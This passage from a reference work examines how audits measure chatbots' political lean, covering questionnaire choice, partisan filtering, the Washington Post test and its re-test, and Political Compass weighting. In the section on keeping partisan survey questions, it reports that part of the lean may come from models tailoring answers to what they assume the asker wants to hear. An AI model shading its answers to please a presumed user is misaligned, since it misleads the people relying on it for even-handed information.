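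Although the models sided with the right on some policy areas, they matched left-leaning parties best overall. When Llama 2 70B reliably rejected a statement, it agreed with left-leaning parties about four times as often as with right-leaning ones, even though right-leaning parties reject more statements in general. A questionnaire with more statements on policing and public spending, and fewer on welfare and the environment, could have given a different result.

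The reliability tests remove more statements from some policy areas than from others, and they remove different statements for each model. Flan-T5, for instance, gave too few reliable answers on migration and on law and order to establish its stance on either. Two models tested on the same 239 statements may therefore be scored on different mixes of issues.

### Whether the exceptions persist

In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) tested three openly available model families, OLMo 3, Falcon2 and Pythia, on the same statements. They used 72 combinations of wording and instruction for each statement and collected 30 answers to each combination, or 2,160 answers per statement. The table compares the two sets of results, leaving out the smallest models from 2024 and Pythia, which often gave invalid answers.

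| Policy area | Usual side | Larger models, 2024 | OLMo 3 and Falcon2, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| More environmental protection | Left | Support | Support |
| Larger welfare state | Left | Support | Support |
| Liberal society | Left | Support | Support |
| Open foreign policy | Left | Mostly no clear stance | Support |
| Restrictive migration policy | Right | No clear stance | Opposition |
| Free-market economics | Right | Moderate support | Opposition |
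| Restraint in public finances | Right | Moderate support | Opposition |
| Law and order | Right | Mostly support | Very weak stance |

In 2024 the larger models leaned right on three of the eight areas. The later results generally lean left on seven, although some individual stances are not statistically significant, and are close to neutral on the eighth. In these results, law and order differs from welfare only in the strength of the lean. An auditor could shrink the measured lean by concentrating on law and order but would struggle to reverse it.

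Both the models and the scoring changed between the two studies, so the results are not enough to conclude that chatbots moved left. The earlier results use only statements that passed every reliability test, while the later ones average a model's answers across all versions of a statement. If a model's answers vary with the wording, averaging pulls its stance towards zero, which may account for part of the weakening on law and order. Averaging is a poor explanation for the change on free-market economics, where moderate support became opposition. The models in the three newer families are also fairly small, with between 7 and 12 billion parameters, and none is a leading commercial chatbot.

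The 2025 work offers some evidence that the differences between areas are more than noise. The researchers also estimated the stance of documents in the models' training data on the same eight areas. The stances of the documents and the models correlated at 0.88 on average, and both had the weakest signal on law and order. Each correlation rests on only eight points and does not prove that the documents caused the models' positions. The program that classified the documents was least precise on law and order, where 69% of its labels were correct, so errors could have hidden a clearer stance.

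Law and order may be a poor category. The annotators of the 239 statements agreed less about it than about any of the other seven areas, and a neutral average could result from firm but opposite positions on sentencing and policing.

### More and less divisive topics

Auditors tend to choose the issues that divide the parties most, so it would be useful to know whether chatbots show less political lean on other issues. In *Beyond Partisan Leaning*, Peng, Yang and colleagues (2024) tested 43 models from the United States, China, Europe and the Middle East on nine American topics. They classed four as highly polarised: the presidential election, immigration, abortion and "issue ownership" (which party people trust more on a given problem). The five less polarised topics were climate change, discrimination, foreign policy, misinformation and the country's most important problems. Most of the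 questions came from the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey, and the researchers asked every model each question ten times.

On the polarised topics, they counted each answer as pro-Democrat, pro-Republican or neutral and calculated

Directional score = (Democratic answers − Republican answers) / all answers

Weighted score = directional score × (1 − H / maximum H)

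H is entropy, which measures how widely the answers are spread over the categories. It is zero when all the answers fall into one category and highest when they divide evenly. Positive scores mean a Democratic lean. A model with 80% Democratic and 20% Republican answers has a directional score of 0.60 but a weighted score of 0.33.

The 41 models with usable answers had a mean weighted score of 0.23, ranging from −0.39 to 1.00. Peng and colleagues classed ten models as left-leaning, 19 as centre-left and 12 as centre-right. So even on highly partisan questions, more than a quarter of the models did not lean towards the Democrats. The labelling is slightly biased towards finding a left lean, because a score of exactly zero counts as centre-left. The models date from 2023 and 2024, and many are much smaller than the leading chatbots.

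A weighted score near zero could also hide Democratic answers on abortion and Republican ones on immigration. Refusals may have changed the mix of topics behind each score, since closed models gave valid answers to only 45% of questions on average, compared with 76% for open models.

For the less polarised topics, Peng and colleagues scored "engagement" rather than left-right lean. Engagement meant concern about climate change and discrimination, support for intervention abroad, accuracy on misinformation, and the number of national problems a model listed. The average was 3.15 out of 5 for climate change and 3.51 for discrimination. These scores cannot be compared with the partisan scores to determine whether a chatbot's lean is weaker on less divisive issues.

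A model's position on partisan topics is an imperfect guide to its answers elsewhere. When the researchers grouped 34 models by their engagement scores, six of the centre-right models fell into a group with little concern about climate change and foreign policy. Yet the group most concerned about discrimination included both centre-left and centre-right models. The association between political position and engagement group was statistically significant (p = 0.042), but the test is unreliable because the 34 models were spread over 12 combinations, with few in each. The link with climate concern also casts doubt on the idea that climate change is a less partisan topic in the United States.

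### Whether one score is meaningful

Some researchers conclude from such differences that a single left–right score is inadequate. In *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026) found that closed models were markedly more progressive than open ones on cultural questions, and called for audits that measure several dimensions. Ceron and colleagues (2024) distinguish a political bias, a stable preference on a particular policy, from a political worldview, which also requires consistency across policies. By that standard, the models they tested had biases but no consistent worldview, and they advised caution in assigning any of them an overall leaning.

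Their evidence supports the distinction, but a score can be informative without describing a worldview. Many voters hold a mix of left-wing and right-wing opinions, and an average can still show which are more common. An auditor needs to know whether another sensible set of issues would give an average on the same side of zero.

Many of the models in these studies would probably still lean left if different issues were chosen. The 24 left-leaning topics out of 30, the Post's results for OpenAI's model and the 2025 results by policy area all show a left lean, although they come from different questions and methods. A selection of economic, social and security issues made without knowledge of the answers would be unlikely to place any of these models right of centre. Attributing their left lean to the choice of issues therefore requires showing that the lists themselves are tilted, because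 choosing different issues from the same lists is not enough to explain it.

The direction of the lean is less certain for models near the centre. A different choice of issues could much more easily change it for the Google and DeepSeek averages, the larger models of 2024 and the 12 centre-right models in Peng and colleagues' sample.

A single score is least useful to those who, like pension advisers or police departments, want to know what a chatbot will say about a particular policy. For them, the results by issue are more informative, provided that the test asks several questions on each issue.

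### Issues nobody asked about

All these results describe issues that someone chose to include. Polarization Research Lab calls the 30 American topics some of the most salient in the country's politics, so they are not a random sample of political questions. The widely used model's left lean on 24 of the 30 topics therefore doesn't show that it leans left on 80% of all political questions.

The possible error is easy to express. Suppose the issues in an audit make up a share s of all politics, and a model's mean stance on them is m. If its mean stance on everything else is u, its overall score is

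L = s × m + (1 − s) × u

The audit estimates m but provides no direct information about u, which could be anywhere from −1 to +1. If m is −0.5, the overall lean is certain to be left only if the audit's issues make up more than two-thirds of politics, and nobody can measure that share.

This is the worst case, since a model that leans left on most prominent disputes is unlikely to take the most right-wing position on everything else. That reasoning relies on an assumption about how political views fit together, based largely on people, and the 2024 models' support for both welfare and law and order is a reason to treat it with caution. Less prominent matters such as farm subsidies, planning rules or defence procurement may have little to do with the disputes that dominate national campaigns, and a chatbot may well be neutral on many of them.

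Westwood, Grimmer and Hall widened their list somewhat by asking respondents what else they would ask a chatbot and adding some of their suggestions. This brought in questions the researchers had overlooked, but the method still favours issues that come easily to mind.

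## United States partisan questions and what happens when they are added or removed

Most of the issues that auditors ask about come from American politics, and Democrats and Republicans strongly disagree on many of them. Removing some of these questions has had opposite effects on the measured lean. Törnberg and Schimmel kept only the most partisan questions from a large set of American survey items, and the measured left lean grew. The measured lean shrank when a critic of the Washington Post's test dropped the questions on which either side's answer had little support in its own party.

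### How American the questions are

Several item sets, including those of Peng and colleagues and Wachter and colleagues, cover only American issues. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review of how researchers apply human questionnaires to chatbots, lists Pew's American Trends Panel and the American National Election Studies as sources of US-focused political questions. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that earlier studies concentrated on issues such as US elections, gun control and healthcare. It tested nine models on 24 issues, most of which earlier work had not covered.

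Newly written questions can also focus on the United States. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) used GPT-5.6 Sol to generate 2,000 questions with left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral wording. The instructions called for contested issues in the United States and encouraged loaded terms that real people use, such as "cancel culture". Using 2,000 questions instead of 30 covers more of American politics, but not the politics of other countries.

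Some studies draw on material from outside the United States. Ceron and colleagues took their 239 statements from seven European countries, and Lim and Röttger (2026) wrote 36,000 prompts about 60 issues, balanced between American and Chinese sources.

The Political Compass Test is also an exception. Törnberg and Schimmel list all 62 of its statements, and the count by subject below was made for this reference. A statement counts as specific to the United States if it names an American institution, law, party or public figure, or makes sense only in relation to one. The narrow count of culture-war items covers statements directly about abortion, guns, gender roles, sexual orientation or race. The broad count adds sexual conduct, religion, immigration and relations between peoples. Each statement counts once.

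| Subject | Statements | What they are about |
|---|---|---|
| Abortion | 1 | Banning it unless the woman's life is in danger |
| Guns | 0 | |
| Gender roles and sexual orientation | 3 | Mothers as homemakers, adoption by same-sex couples, whether anyone is naturally homosexual |
| Race | 1 | Whether "our race" has superior qualities |
| Narrow count | 5 (8%) | |
| Sexual conduct | 4 | Sex outside marriage, pornography, private sexual behaviour, openness about sex |
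| Religion | 2 | Religion as a condition of morality, religious values in schools |
| Immigration and relations between peoples | 3 | Integration of immigrants, keeping different people apart, "savage" and "civilised" peoples |
| Broad count | 14 (23%) | |

None of the 62 statements is specific to the United States. Counting the culture-war statements takes more judgement. The statement about keeping different people apart is arguably about race, and including it would raise the narrow count to six. Including the death penalty and cannabis would raise the broad count to 16, or 26%. On any of these definitions, at least seven in ten statements are not about culture-war issues.

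All six models that Törnberg and Schimmel tested scored left of centre on the Political Compass, which has no questions about American institutions, so such questions are not necessary for a left-leaning result. The test is still not neutral, because some of its statements are so extreme that most moderate conservatives would give the left-coded answer. Examples include the statements that people with serious inheritable disabilities should not be allowed to reproduce and that a one-party state has a significant advantage.

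The 30 topics that Westwood, Grimmer and Hall chose, which the Washington Post later reused, are much more specific to the United States. A British or German auditor would have no reason to ask about the electoral college or *Citizens United*. But the list also includes the death penalty and taxes on the wealthy, which people debate in many countries.

### Why auditors favour these questions

Survey data are one reason auditors use United States partisan questions. To compare a chatbot with Democrats and Republicans, an auditor has to know how members of each party answer, and Pew publishes this for well over a thousand questions. Data also influence the choice of countries. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) covers ten contentious topics in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia. Its researchers chose these countries because all three have established national election surveys and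 share a language. An auditor who follows the same reasoning will seldom test chatbots on the politics of countries with little polling.

Questions that divide the parties more sharply are also more informative. If 80% of Democrats and 30% of Republicans support a proposal, an auditor can infer a good deal about a respondent's politics from their answer. If the figures are 52% and 48%, the auditor can infer almost nothing from one answer and would need a great many such questions to place anyone politically.

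Familiarity also influences the choice of issues, especially for newspapers. The Post described its questions as covering "hot-button political issues", according to Mediaite. Readers immediately understand what it means for a chatbot to oppose the death penalty, but they would need an explanation of its view on dairy quotas.

Auditors also reuse each other's questions. Törnberg and Schimmel selected their Pew items using the criteria that Santurkar and colleagues had used in 2023. This makes results comparable, but it also repeats an early audit's choice of issues in later ones.

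### Keeping only the most partisan survey questions

In April 2026 Törnberg and Schimmel asked six models 1,540 questions from 15 rounds of a Pew survey between 2017 and 2021. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-R1.

The comparison of each model's answers with those of Democratic-leaning and Republican-leaning respondents used the Wasserstein distance, also known as the earth mover's distance. This is the least work needed to turn one set of answers into the other, where work is the share of answers moved multiplied by the number of steps they move along the answer options. Moving answers from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree" therefore adds more to the distance than moving the same share of answers to "somewhat agree", whereas a simple comparison of percentages would ignore the order of the options.

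For a question with k options in order, let F₁ be the share of one group that chose the first option, F₂ the share that chose either of the first two, and so on, and let G₁, G₂ and so on be the same for the other group. If the options are evenly spaced, the distance, scaled to run from 0 to 1, is

Distance = (|F₁ − G₁| + |F₂ − G₂| + … + |Fₖ₋₁ − Gₖ₋₁|) / (k − 1)

In this made-up example, a model answers "somewhat agree" to a question. The main test recorded one answer per question, so all of the model's weight is on that option.

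| | Strongly agree | Somewhat agree | Somewhat disagree | Strongly disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 50% | 30% | 15% | 5% |
| Republicans | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
| Model | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The model is 0.25 from the Democrats and 0.40 from the Republicans, so this question counts as closer to Democrats. A model that chose "strongly agree" would also be 0.25 from the Democrats, but 0.67 from the Republicans. Either answer would add one question to the Democratic total, because the total records which party a model is closer to, not by how much. A moderate Democrat and someone well to the left of the party could therefore have the same score.

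The six models were closer to Democrats on 57–63% of all 1,540 questions. The range was 70–77% on the 500 questions with the largest partisan gaps and 75–82% on the 293 with a gap above 0.2. Those 293 are among the 500, so the shares on the remaining questions can be roughly estimated. The two estimates in the table assume that the models with the lowest and highest shares are the same in every group of questions.

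| Pew questions | Number | Closer to Democrats |
|---|---|---|
| Partisan gap above 0.2 | 293 | 75–82% |
| Rest of the 500 most partisan | 207 | about 63–70% |
| All others | 1,040 | about 51–56% |
| Total | 1,540 | 57–63% |

On two-thirds of the questions, then, the models were closer to Democrats only slightly more than half the time. This does not show that their answers were politically balanced, because questions that Democrats and Republicans answer almost identically pull the share towards 50%, whatever the model's politics. Any answer to such a question is about equally far from both parties. Which party is closer may depend on a percentage point or two, and that difference may itself be sampling error in the survey.

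Adding or removing questions can change the measured lean substantially. Suppose a model sides with Democrats whenever the parties clearly differ, but they clearly differ on only half the questions. The model will be closer to Democrats on all of those questions and on about half of the others, or about 75% in total. If an auditor removes the questions on which the parties don't clearly differ, the share rises to 100% even though the model's answers stay the same.

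Part of the increase that Törnberg and Schimmel found therefore arises because a lean is easier to detect when the parties are further apart. Their figures do not show that chatbots lean further left on divisive issues than on others. To test that, a researcher could take the model's distance from Republicans, subtract its distance from Democrats and divide by the distance between the two parties. The result is 1 if the model answers just as Democrats do, −1 if it answers just as Republicans do, and 0.36 in the example above. Averaging this measure within each group of questions would show whether the lean grows with the partisan gap, although the measure would still be unreliable where the gap is tiny.

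But the filter cannot create a lean by itself, because a model that sided with each party equally often would still have a share of about 50% on the most partisan questions. The observed shares of 75–82% are good evidence that all six models favoured the Democratic side on the questions that divided the parties.

Some of that lean may come from what the models assume about the person asking. On the 30 most partisan questions, Törnberg and Schimmel asked the models which answer the asker wanted to hear. With no information about the asker, the models named the Democrats' preferred option 75% of the time and the Republicans' 11%. A model can please a presumed Democrat only where the parties differ, so selecting partisan questions would make this tendency more visible, along with any preference of the model's own. The researchers warn that a model's account of what an asker wants may not match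 what drives its answers.

The partisan gaps were also measured several years before the chatbots answered, and the questions that divide the parties may have changed since 2018.

### The Washington Post's 30 questions

The Post's test sorted answers by the arguments they contained and did not compare them with survey responses. Besides the results for GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, The Decoder reports that DeepSeek V4 Pro gave only left-leaning arguments in 70% of its answers, Grok 4.3 in 40% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 7%. Even Arya, a chatbot that the right-wing platform Gab says it built on conservative principles, did so in half.

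One question was whether the United States should use its military to conquer new territory for resources. Only Gemini offered an argument in favour, which was that expansion could strengthen the American economy. The Post counted opposition to conquest as left-leaning, but many conservatives oppose it too, so an answer that rejects it outright is weak evidence of a left lean.

A critic who made this objection repeated the test with GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 and posted the results on the online forum LessWrong. He first used the Post's instructions and got similar results. He then removed the 30-word limit, then the rest of the instructions, and finally the questions he considered fringe. The table shows the share of answers with only left-leaning arguments.

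| Test conditions | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| The Post's published result | 80.0% | 43.3% |
| Replication with the Post's instructions | Similar | 38.0% |
| No word limit | 62.0% | 16.7% |
| None of the Post's instructions | 34.0% | 9.3% |
| No instructions and no fringe questions | 15.8% | 0% |

Only the last step changes which issues are covered. The critic asked the same 30 questions in every earlier step, so GPT-5.5's fall from 80.0% to 34.0% came from changes to the prompt. The 30-word limit explains much of the fall, because it leaves a chatbot little room to present a second side. The other instructions set a ninth-grade reading level, banned the first person and told the model not to give "the essay" a title. When the critic removed them one at a time, the title instruction seemed to matter more than the reading level, but the difference was within the margin of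 error. He suspects that the word "essay" encourages a model to argue for one side.

Finally, he rescored the answers he had collected without instructions, leaving out those to fringe questions. Removing these questions lowered GPT-5.5's left-only share by 18 percentage points, while the prompt accounted for a fall of 46 points. For Claude, starting from the replication's 38.0%, the prompt accounted for 29 points and the questions for nine. For both models, the prompt explains about three-quarters of the total fall.

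That split depends on the order of the steps, and the critic did not report what happens if the fringe questions are removed first and the Post's instructions stay. The published figures still limit how much the fringe questions could explain. The replication's last step scored 95 answers per model, which fits 19 questions asked five times each, so the critic dropped 11 of the 30. GPT-5.5 gave 24 left-only answers in the Post's own test. Even if all 11 dropped questions were among those 24, 13 of the remaining 19 answers would be left-only, or 68%. Fringe questions alone therefore cannot explain the Post's result for GPT-5.5. They could explain much more of the result for Claude, whose 13 left-only answers could fall to as few as two out of 19, or 11%.

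### What the critic counted as fringe

The critic kept a question only if at least 30% of Democrats favoured the left-leaning answer and at least 30% of Republicans favoured the right-leaning one. The question about military conquest failed this test. He lists other positions coded as right-wing that most conservatives would reject, such as that Russia is an ally, that labour unions should be banned and that America needs authoritarianism.

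The percentages suggest that each of the 30 questions had five answers. If so, GPT-5.5 gave left-only answers 65% of the time on the 11 dropped questions, compared with 16% on the 19 that remained. For Claude, the rates would be 25% and 0%. We would expect this difference if few people defend the right-coded positions in the dropped questions.

The rule is reasonable because treating "both sides" as the balanced answer makes sense only when each side has substantial support. Otherwise a chatbot can avoid a left-leaning score only by saying something in favor of a position that most people on the right reject.

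Even so, the critic applied his own rule to a result he was disputing. A threshold of 20% would have kept more questions and one of 40% fewer, but he does not report results for either. Questions can also cross the threshold as parties change. The critic points out that most Republicans once cited evidence against tariffs, and that Trump's supporters have since taken up positions that used to be outside the mainstream. A rule based on current party opinion would admit such positions as soon as enough Republicans adopted them, while a chatbot's answer might stay the same.

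The rule also does not remove loaded wording. In one question, the Post asked whether government should decide what colleges teach or academic freedom should prevail. Conservatives who want some public say over the curriculum are unlikely to describe themselves as opponents of academic freedom. A chatbot that endorses academic freedom may be reacting to the phrase rather than the policy.

### How far the re-test can be trusted

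The rule also favours questions that are easy to answer from both sides. If at least three in ten members of each party support their side's answer, a chatbot can easily find well-known arguments for both. The left-only share could therefore be expected to fall somewhat, even for a chatbot that always preferred the left-wing conclusion and merely mentioned the other side.

The critic tested for this by scoring the answers again under stricter criteria. His percentages are consistent with the 95 answers left after he dropped the fringe questions. He found at least some preference for the left in 72.6% of GPT-5.5's answers, although only 21.1% failed to seriously consider right-leaning arguments. In a separate rating of each answer's overall position, 67.4% were left of centre, mostly moderately, and 10.5% were solidly left. The 15.8% figure in the table therefore shows that GPT-5.5 usually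 mentioned both sides, but not that it was neutral between them.

Claude scored as much more balanced. Some leftward preference appeared in 29.5% of its answers, and 81.1% declined to favour either side. Here the stricter scoring supports the critic's conclusion that the Post's method exaggerated the lean.

Both sets of scores come from language models. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 judged answers from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, so the judges came from the same two companies as the models under test. The checks are reassuring for the simple sorting into left, right or both. GPT-5.6 Sol agreed with the Post on 178 of 180 labels, and the critic agreed with GPT-5.6 Sol on all 30 answers he reviewed without seeing its scores. The judges differed more over the answers without a word limit, where Claude Fable 5 sometimes accepted a brief mention of the right-wing case as presenting both sides.

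The stricter scores require more judgement, so using models to grade them is a greater concern. In *AI's Political Architecture*, Hall reports that language models' ratings of political bias often differ from the public's. Models may also differ from each other. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, two models grading its test of even-handedness may have given different weight to parts of the same instructions. The figure of 72.6% could therefore change considerably with a different judge or a panel of voters.

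The small number of questions is another weakness. The 95 answers come from only 19 questions, and if a model tends to answer a question the same way each time, the repeated answers add little information. The standard error of GPT-5.5's 15.8% is then about eight percentage points. Three questions that always drew a left-only answer would produce the whole figure.

Neither the Post's newspaper investigation nor the re-test, a forum post, was peer reviewed, and the re-test covers only two of the Post's six models. Its code and data are public, so others can check the scoring or try a different threshold. The re-test is fairly convincing on how much the instructions matter, because the falls are large and appear in both models. The effect of dropping fringe questions is plausible but less certain, since it depends on one person's rule and a handful of questions.

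### Why the filters work in opposite directions

Both filters tend to remove questions on which the parties agree, but they have opposite effects, mainly because the two audits score those questions differently. Törnberg and Schimmel compared a chatbot with each party, so a question on which the parties agreed was about equally likely to count for either party. Under the Post's fixed categories, the same kind of question could count as left-leaning almost every time if the view both parties shared was labelled left.

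In a hypothetical test of 20 questions, ten divide the parties and ten do not. A chatbot takes the Democratic side on eight of the divisive questions. On the ten questions that do not divide the parties, it gives the answer nearly everyone gives, which the answer key labels as left.

| Scoring method | Left or Democratic on all 20 | On the ten divisive questions |
|---|---|---|
| Closer to Democrats or Republicans | 13 (65%) | 8 (80%) |
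| Fixed answer key | 18 (90%) | 8 (80%) |

The ten uncontroversial questions add about five to the Democratic total under the comparison with the parties, and ten to the left-wing total under the fixed key. When they are removed and only divisive questions remain, the party-comparison score rises from 65% to 80% and the fixed-key score falls from 90% to 80%, although the chatbot's answers have not changed.

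With a fixed key, the effect of uncontroversial questions depends on which view the parties share. If the key labelled the shared answers as right-wing, the chatbot would give left-wing answers to only eight of the 20 questions, or 40%, and removing the uncontroversial questions would double that share to 80%. Fringe questions weakened the Post's evidence for a left lean because their unpopular answers were mostly on the right. Questions about whether to abolish private property or open every border would instead weaken evidence for a right lean, because their unpopular answers are on the left.

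The rules also differ. Suppose 98% of Democrats and 72% of Republicans reject a right-wing proposal. With only two possible answers, the partisan gap is 0.26, so the question would pass Törnberg and Schimmel's 0.2 threshold, but the critic would drop it because only 28% of Republicans support the proposal. If 55% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans chose the left-wing answer to another question, the critic would keep it, but it would fail the 0.2 threshold because the partisan gap is only 0.10.

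The answer format adds to the contrast. The Pew questions required the models to choose a single option, so they could not present both sides of a divisive issue. In the Post's test they could, and the critic's version gave them more opportunity to do so. Focusing on live disputes therefore made the models' choices between the parties clearer in the Pew test, but left the critic's version with mostly questions on which the models presented both sides.

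## Economic and social questions in the Political Compass Test

Removing a question from an audit amounts to giving it a weight of zero. An auditor who keeps every question still has to decide how much each one counts. Researchers who use the Political Compass Test usually rely on its website's weights, which the site does not publish.

### Recovering the scoring

The researchers behind *Navigating the digital spectrum* worked out the weights by entering answers on the site and studying the results. They generated 372 complete sets of random answers to the 62 statements, submitted each one and recorded the economic and social coordinates that came back. They then assumed that each coordinate is a simple sum:

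Coordinate = constant + points for the answer to statement 1 + … + points for the answer to statement 62

Each statement has four possible answers, so each axis has 248 unknown point values. Random answers vary independently of each other, which lets a regression separate the effect of one statement from the effects of the rest. If the site added a point to all four answers to a statement and subtracted a point from the constant, every result would be the same. The method can therefore recover only the differences between the answers to a statement, but these are enough to score a model.

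Many of the 248 values were zero or followed a regular spacing, so the researchers needed only 50 for the economic axis and 112 for the social one. They fitted the formula to 322 of the answer sets and used it to predict the scores for the other 50. On a scale from −10 to +10, the typical error was 0.0034 points on the economic axis and 0.0033 on the social one. For practical purposes, the formula reproduces the site's scoring exactly, although the site's owners could change the scoring at any time.

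In the reconstruction, 18 statements count only on the economic axis and 43 only on the social axis. The remaining statement, that a genuine free market needs limits on multinationals' power to create monopolies, affects neither score. The researchers checked this by hand on the site, and the coordinates stayed the same whichever answer they chose. Törnberg and Schimmel scored the test with their own key, which coded agreement with that statement as left-wing. A model could therefore earn left-wing points in their audit for an answer that has no effect on its score on the site.

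Conversely, the site counts six statements that Törnberg and Schimmel set aside as not political, such as those about astrology and about people being naturally unlucky, since only the monopolies statement has no weight. A model's answer to the astrology statement can therefore move one of its coordinates by at least 0.36 points, the smallest span of any statement that counts.

*Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues, 2025) used an earlier public reconstruction with 17 economic and 45 social statements. The two versions differ on only two statements. The later version puts one of these on the economic axis instead of the social one, and the totals imply that the earlier version counted the monopolies statement as social. The check on the site supports the later version on monopolies, but neither difference would change a model's score much.

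### What one answer is worth

The table summarises the reconstructed scoring. The total span is the number of statements multiplied by the average movement.

| | Economic axis | Social axis |
|---|---|---|
| Statements that count | 18 | 43 |
| Average movement between the two extreme answers | 1.11 points | 0.47 points |
| Smallest and largest movement | 0.75 to 1.38 | 0.36 to 0.57 |
| Total span | 20.0 points | 20.2 points |
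| Standard deviation under random answering | 1.98 points | 1.24 points |

Both axes span about 20 points because the scoring gives more weight to the economic statements, which are fewer. One economic answer counts about 2.4 times as much on its axis as one social answer does on the other, and even the lightest economic statement outweighs the heaviest social one. The earlier reconstruction also gives a ratio of 2.4, since it divides the raw economic points by 8.0 and the social points by 19.5.

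The economic coordinate therefore depends heavily on a few statements. A model that reversed its answers to three average economic statements, from one extreme to the other, would move 3.3 points on the economic axis. It would have to reverse seven social answers to move as far on the social axis. If the test's writers had chosen three different economic subjects in 2001, a model's economic position could be quite different.

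The two axes no longer count equally when an auditor averages all the statements into one number. Social statements supply 43 of the 61 answers that count, or about 70% of the score. The next table shows three hypothetical models, scored from −1 (left or libertarian) to +1 (right or authoritarian). The last column doubles the weight of economics, roughly as one American quiz does.

| Economic stance | Social stance | All statements equal (30/70) | Axes equal (50/50) | Economics double (67/33) |
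|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | −0.70 | −0.50 | −0.33 |
| −0.6 | +0.3 | +0.03 | −0.15 | −0.30 |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

The first model's lean is more than twice as large in the first of the three scores as in the last column. The second model, whose answers favour more redistribution and stricter social rules, scores almost exactly in the centre when every statement counts equally and clearly on the left when economic statements count double. Weighting does not change the third model's score.

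Törnberg and Schimmel's Political Compass result is a single score that combines social and economic questions. They classify 35 of the 56 political statements (63%) as social and 21 as economic. The six models they tested had average scores between −0.42 and −1.23 on a scale from −2 to +2, but these averages do not show how much of the lean came from each axis.

Item-level results for eight openly available models suggest that how the economic and social axes are weighted would hardly change these models' measured lean. *Navigating the digital spectrum* reports the share of statements on which a model's most likely answer falls on the left or libertarian side, with 50% expected by chance. Averaged over 14 languages and many prompt variations, the largest Gemma 3 model gave such answers to 71% of economic statements and 70% of social ones. The largest Qwen 3 model gave them to 67% and 69%.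 The gap between the axes was at most four percentage points for all eight models. This measure ignores the strength of an answer, and none of the models is a leading commercial chatbot.

### The uneven key

Törnberg and Schimmel coded agreement with 36 statements as right-wing and with 20 as left-wing. Nearly all the imbalance comes from the social questions, where the split is 25 right-wing to 10 left-wing, compared with 11 to 10 for the economic ones. The reconstructed scoring has much the same pattern, with a split of 31 to 12 on the social axis and 9 to 9 on the economic axis.

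On such a test, a habit of agreeing looks like a political view. On Törnberg and Schimmel's scale, a model that mildly agreed with all 62 statements would score 36 points to the right and 20 to the left, for an average of +0.26 per statement. Constant mild disagreement would produce −0.26. On the site's own axes, a model that always chose the same extreme answer would land more than four points from the centre on the social axis but near zero on the economic axis.

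*Navigating the digital spectrum* places a model that always strongly disagrees at +4.36 on the social axis, towards the authoritarian end, but the sign is probably a mistake. The size is about right, since a surplus of 19 statements at half of 0.47 points each gives 4.5. But most of the social statements endorse authority or traditional morality, for instance that children must above all learn to accept discipline, so a model that rejected them all should come out as libertarian. The same researchers' chat experiments support this. When they told models to accept each statement's premise, agreement rose sharply with the statements on racial superiority and the advantages of a one-party state. The social coordinates of all 12 model variants moved in the authoritarian direction, by between 0.59 and 3.12 points, while the economic coordinates moved by 0.81 points at most.

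Törnberg and Schimmel argue that the uneven key strengthens the evidence for a left lean. People tend to agree with survey statements, and if chatbots do too, the key pushes their scores to the right, yet all six models scored on the left. This argument holds only if the models tend to agree. Gurgurov and colleagues found that seven other models disagreed slightly more often than they agreed. A tendency to disagree would push a model's score to the left, so the uneven key could exaggerate its lean.

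However, a model can disagree more often than it agrees without having such a habit. A model that sincerely gave the left-wing answer to all 56 political statements would reject 36 of them, or 64%.

An auditor can separate a model's views from a habit of agreeing or disagreeing by scoring the two kinds of statement separately and averaging the results. A model that gave the same answer to every statement could appear to lean the same way on 72% of the social items without this correction, but would score exactly 50% with it. The social shares reported above include the correction, so a habit of disagreeing cannot account for the largest Gemma model's 70%. The economic statements need no correction because their scoring key is already balanced. The lean in these models is therefore a response to what the statements propose.

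### What the centre means

A model that answers at random will, on average, score zero on both axes, because every statement has two answers on each side of its axis and their points cancel out over many attempts. But a single attempt can score well away from zero. On the economic axis, the standard deviation is nearly two points, so about a third of random attempts would land more than two points from the centre.

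A score near zero can therefore come from moderate views, offsetting views, or answers that do not depend on the statements' content. *Navigating the digital spectrum* reports that the smallest Gemma 3 model stayed close to the centre even though it chose "strongly agree" or "strongly disagree" on nearly four-fifths of the statements. Its answers fell on the left or libertarian side exactly half the time, as expected by chance. When the researchers asked the largest Gemma model to play a centrist, it chose the two extreme answers on only about a quarter of the statements, but its answers were still mostly left and libertarian.

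Studies commonly find that larger models score further towards the libertarian left than smaller ones, as Gurgurov and colleagues did in three model families. Some of the difference may reflect stronger views, but some may arise because small models answer less consistently and their errors move their scores towards zero. On economic statements, the share of left-wing answers in the Gemma 3 family rose from 50% in the smallest model to 71% in the largest. An auditor who saw only the coordinates might call the smallest model the most politically balanced.

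A score of zero does not represent the average citizen's position, even for a model that understands every statement. The researchers know of no substantial revision of the test's statements or weights since 2001. Public opinion has shifted on some of the test's subjects, and the test omits newer disputes. If the average person's view on ten of the 43 social statements had moved towards the libertarian answer by half the distance between the extremes, that person's social coordinate would have moved by about 2.4 points. A chatbot that matched the public perfectly would then score as libertarian.

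The test's makers defend a fixed scale and complain on their site, The Political Compass, about critics who want it to "blow with prevailing political winds". A fixed scale lets an auditor compare models from different years. It can show that one chatbot is to the left of another or has moved since last year, but not that either is to the left of the public.

Pew Research Center took the other approach in a 2012 quiz for Americans. It set the centre of each scale at the average score of registered voters, so "left of centre" meant left of the average registered voter. It also used a logarithm to compress scores beyond those of the most ideological groups in its survey, so someone with extreme views would appear closer to everyone else than they would have on the raw scale.

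### How to choose the weights

An auditor can reduce an economic and a social score to one number in several ways, each based on a different idea of what the number is for.

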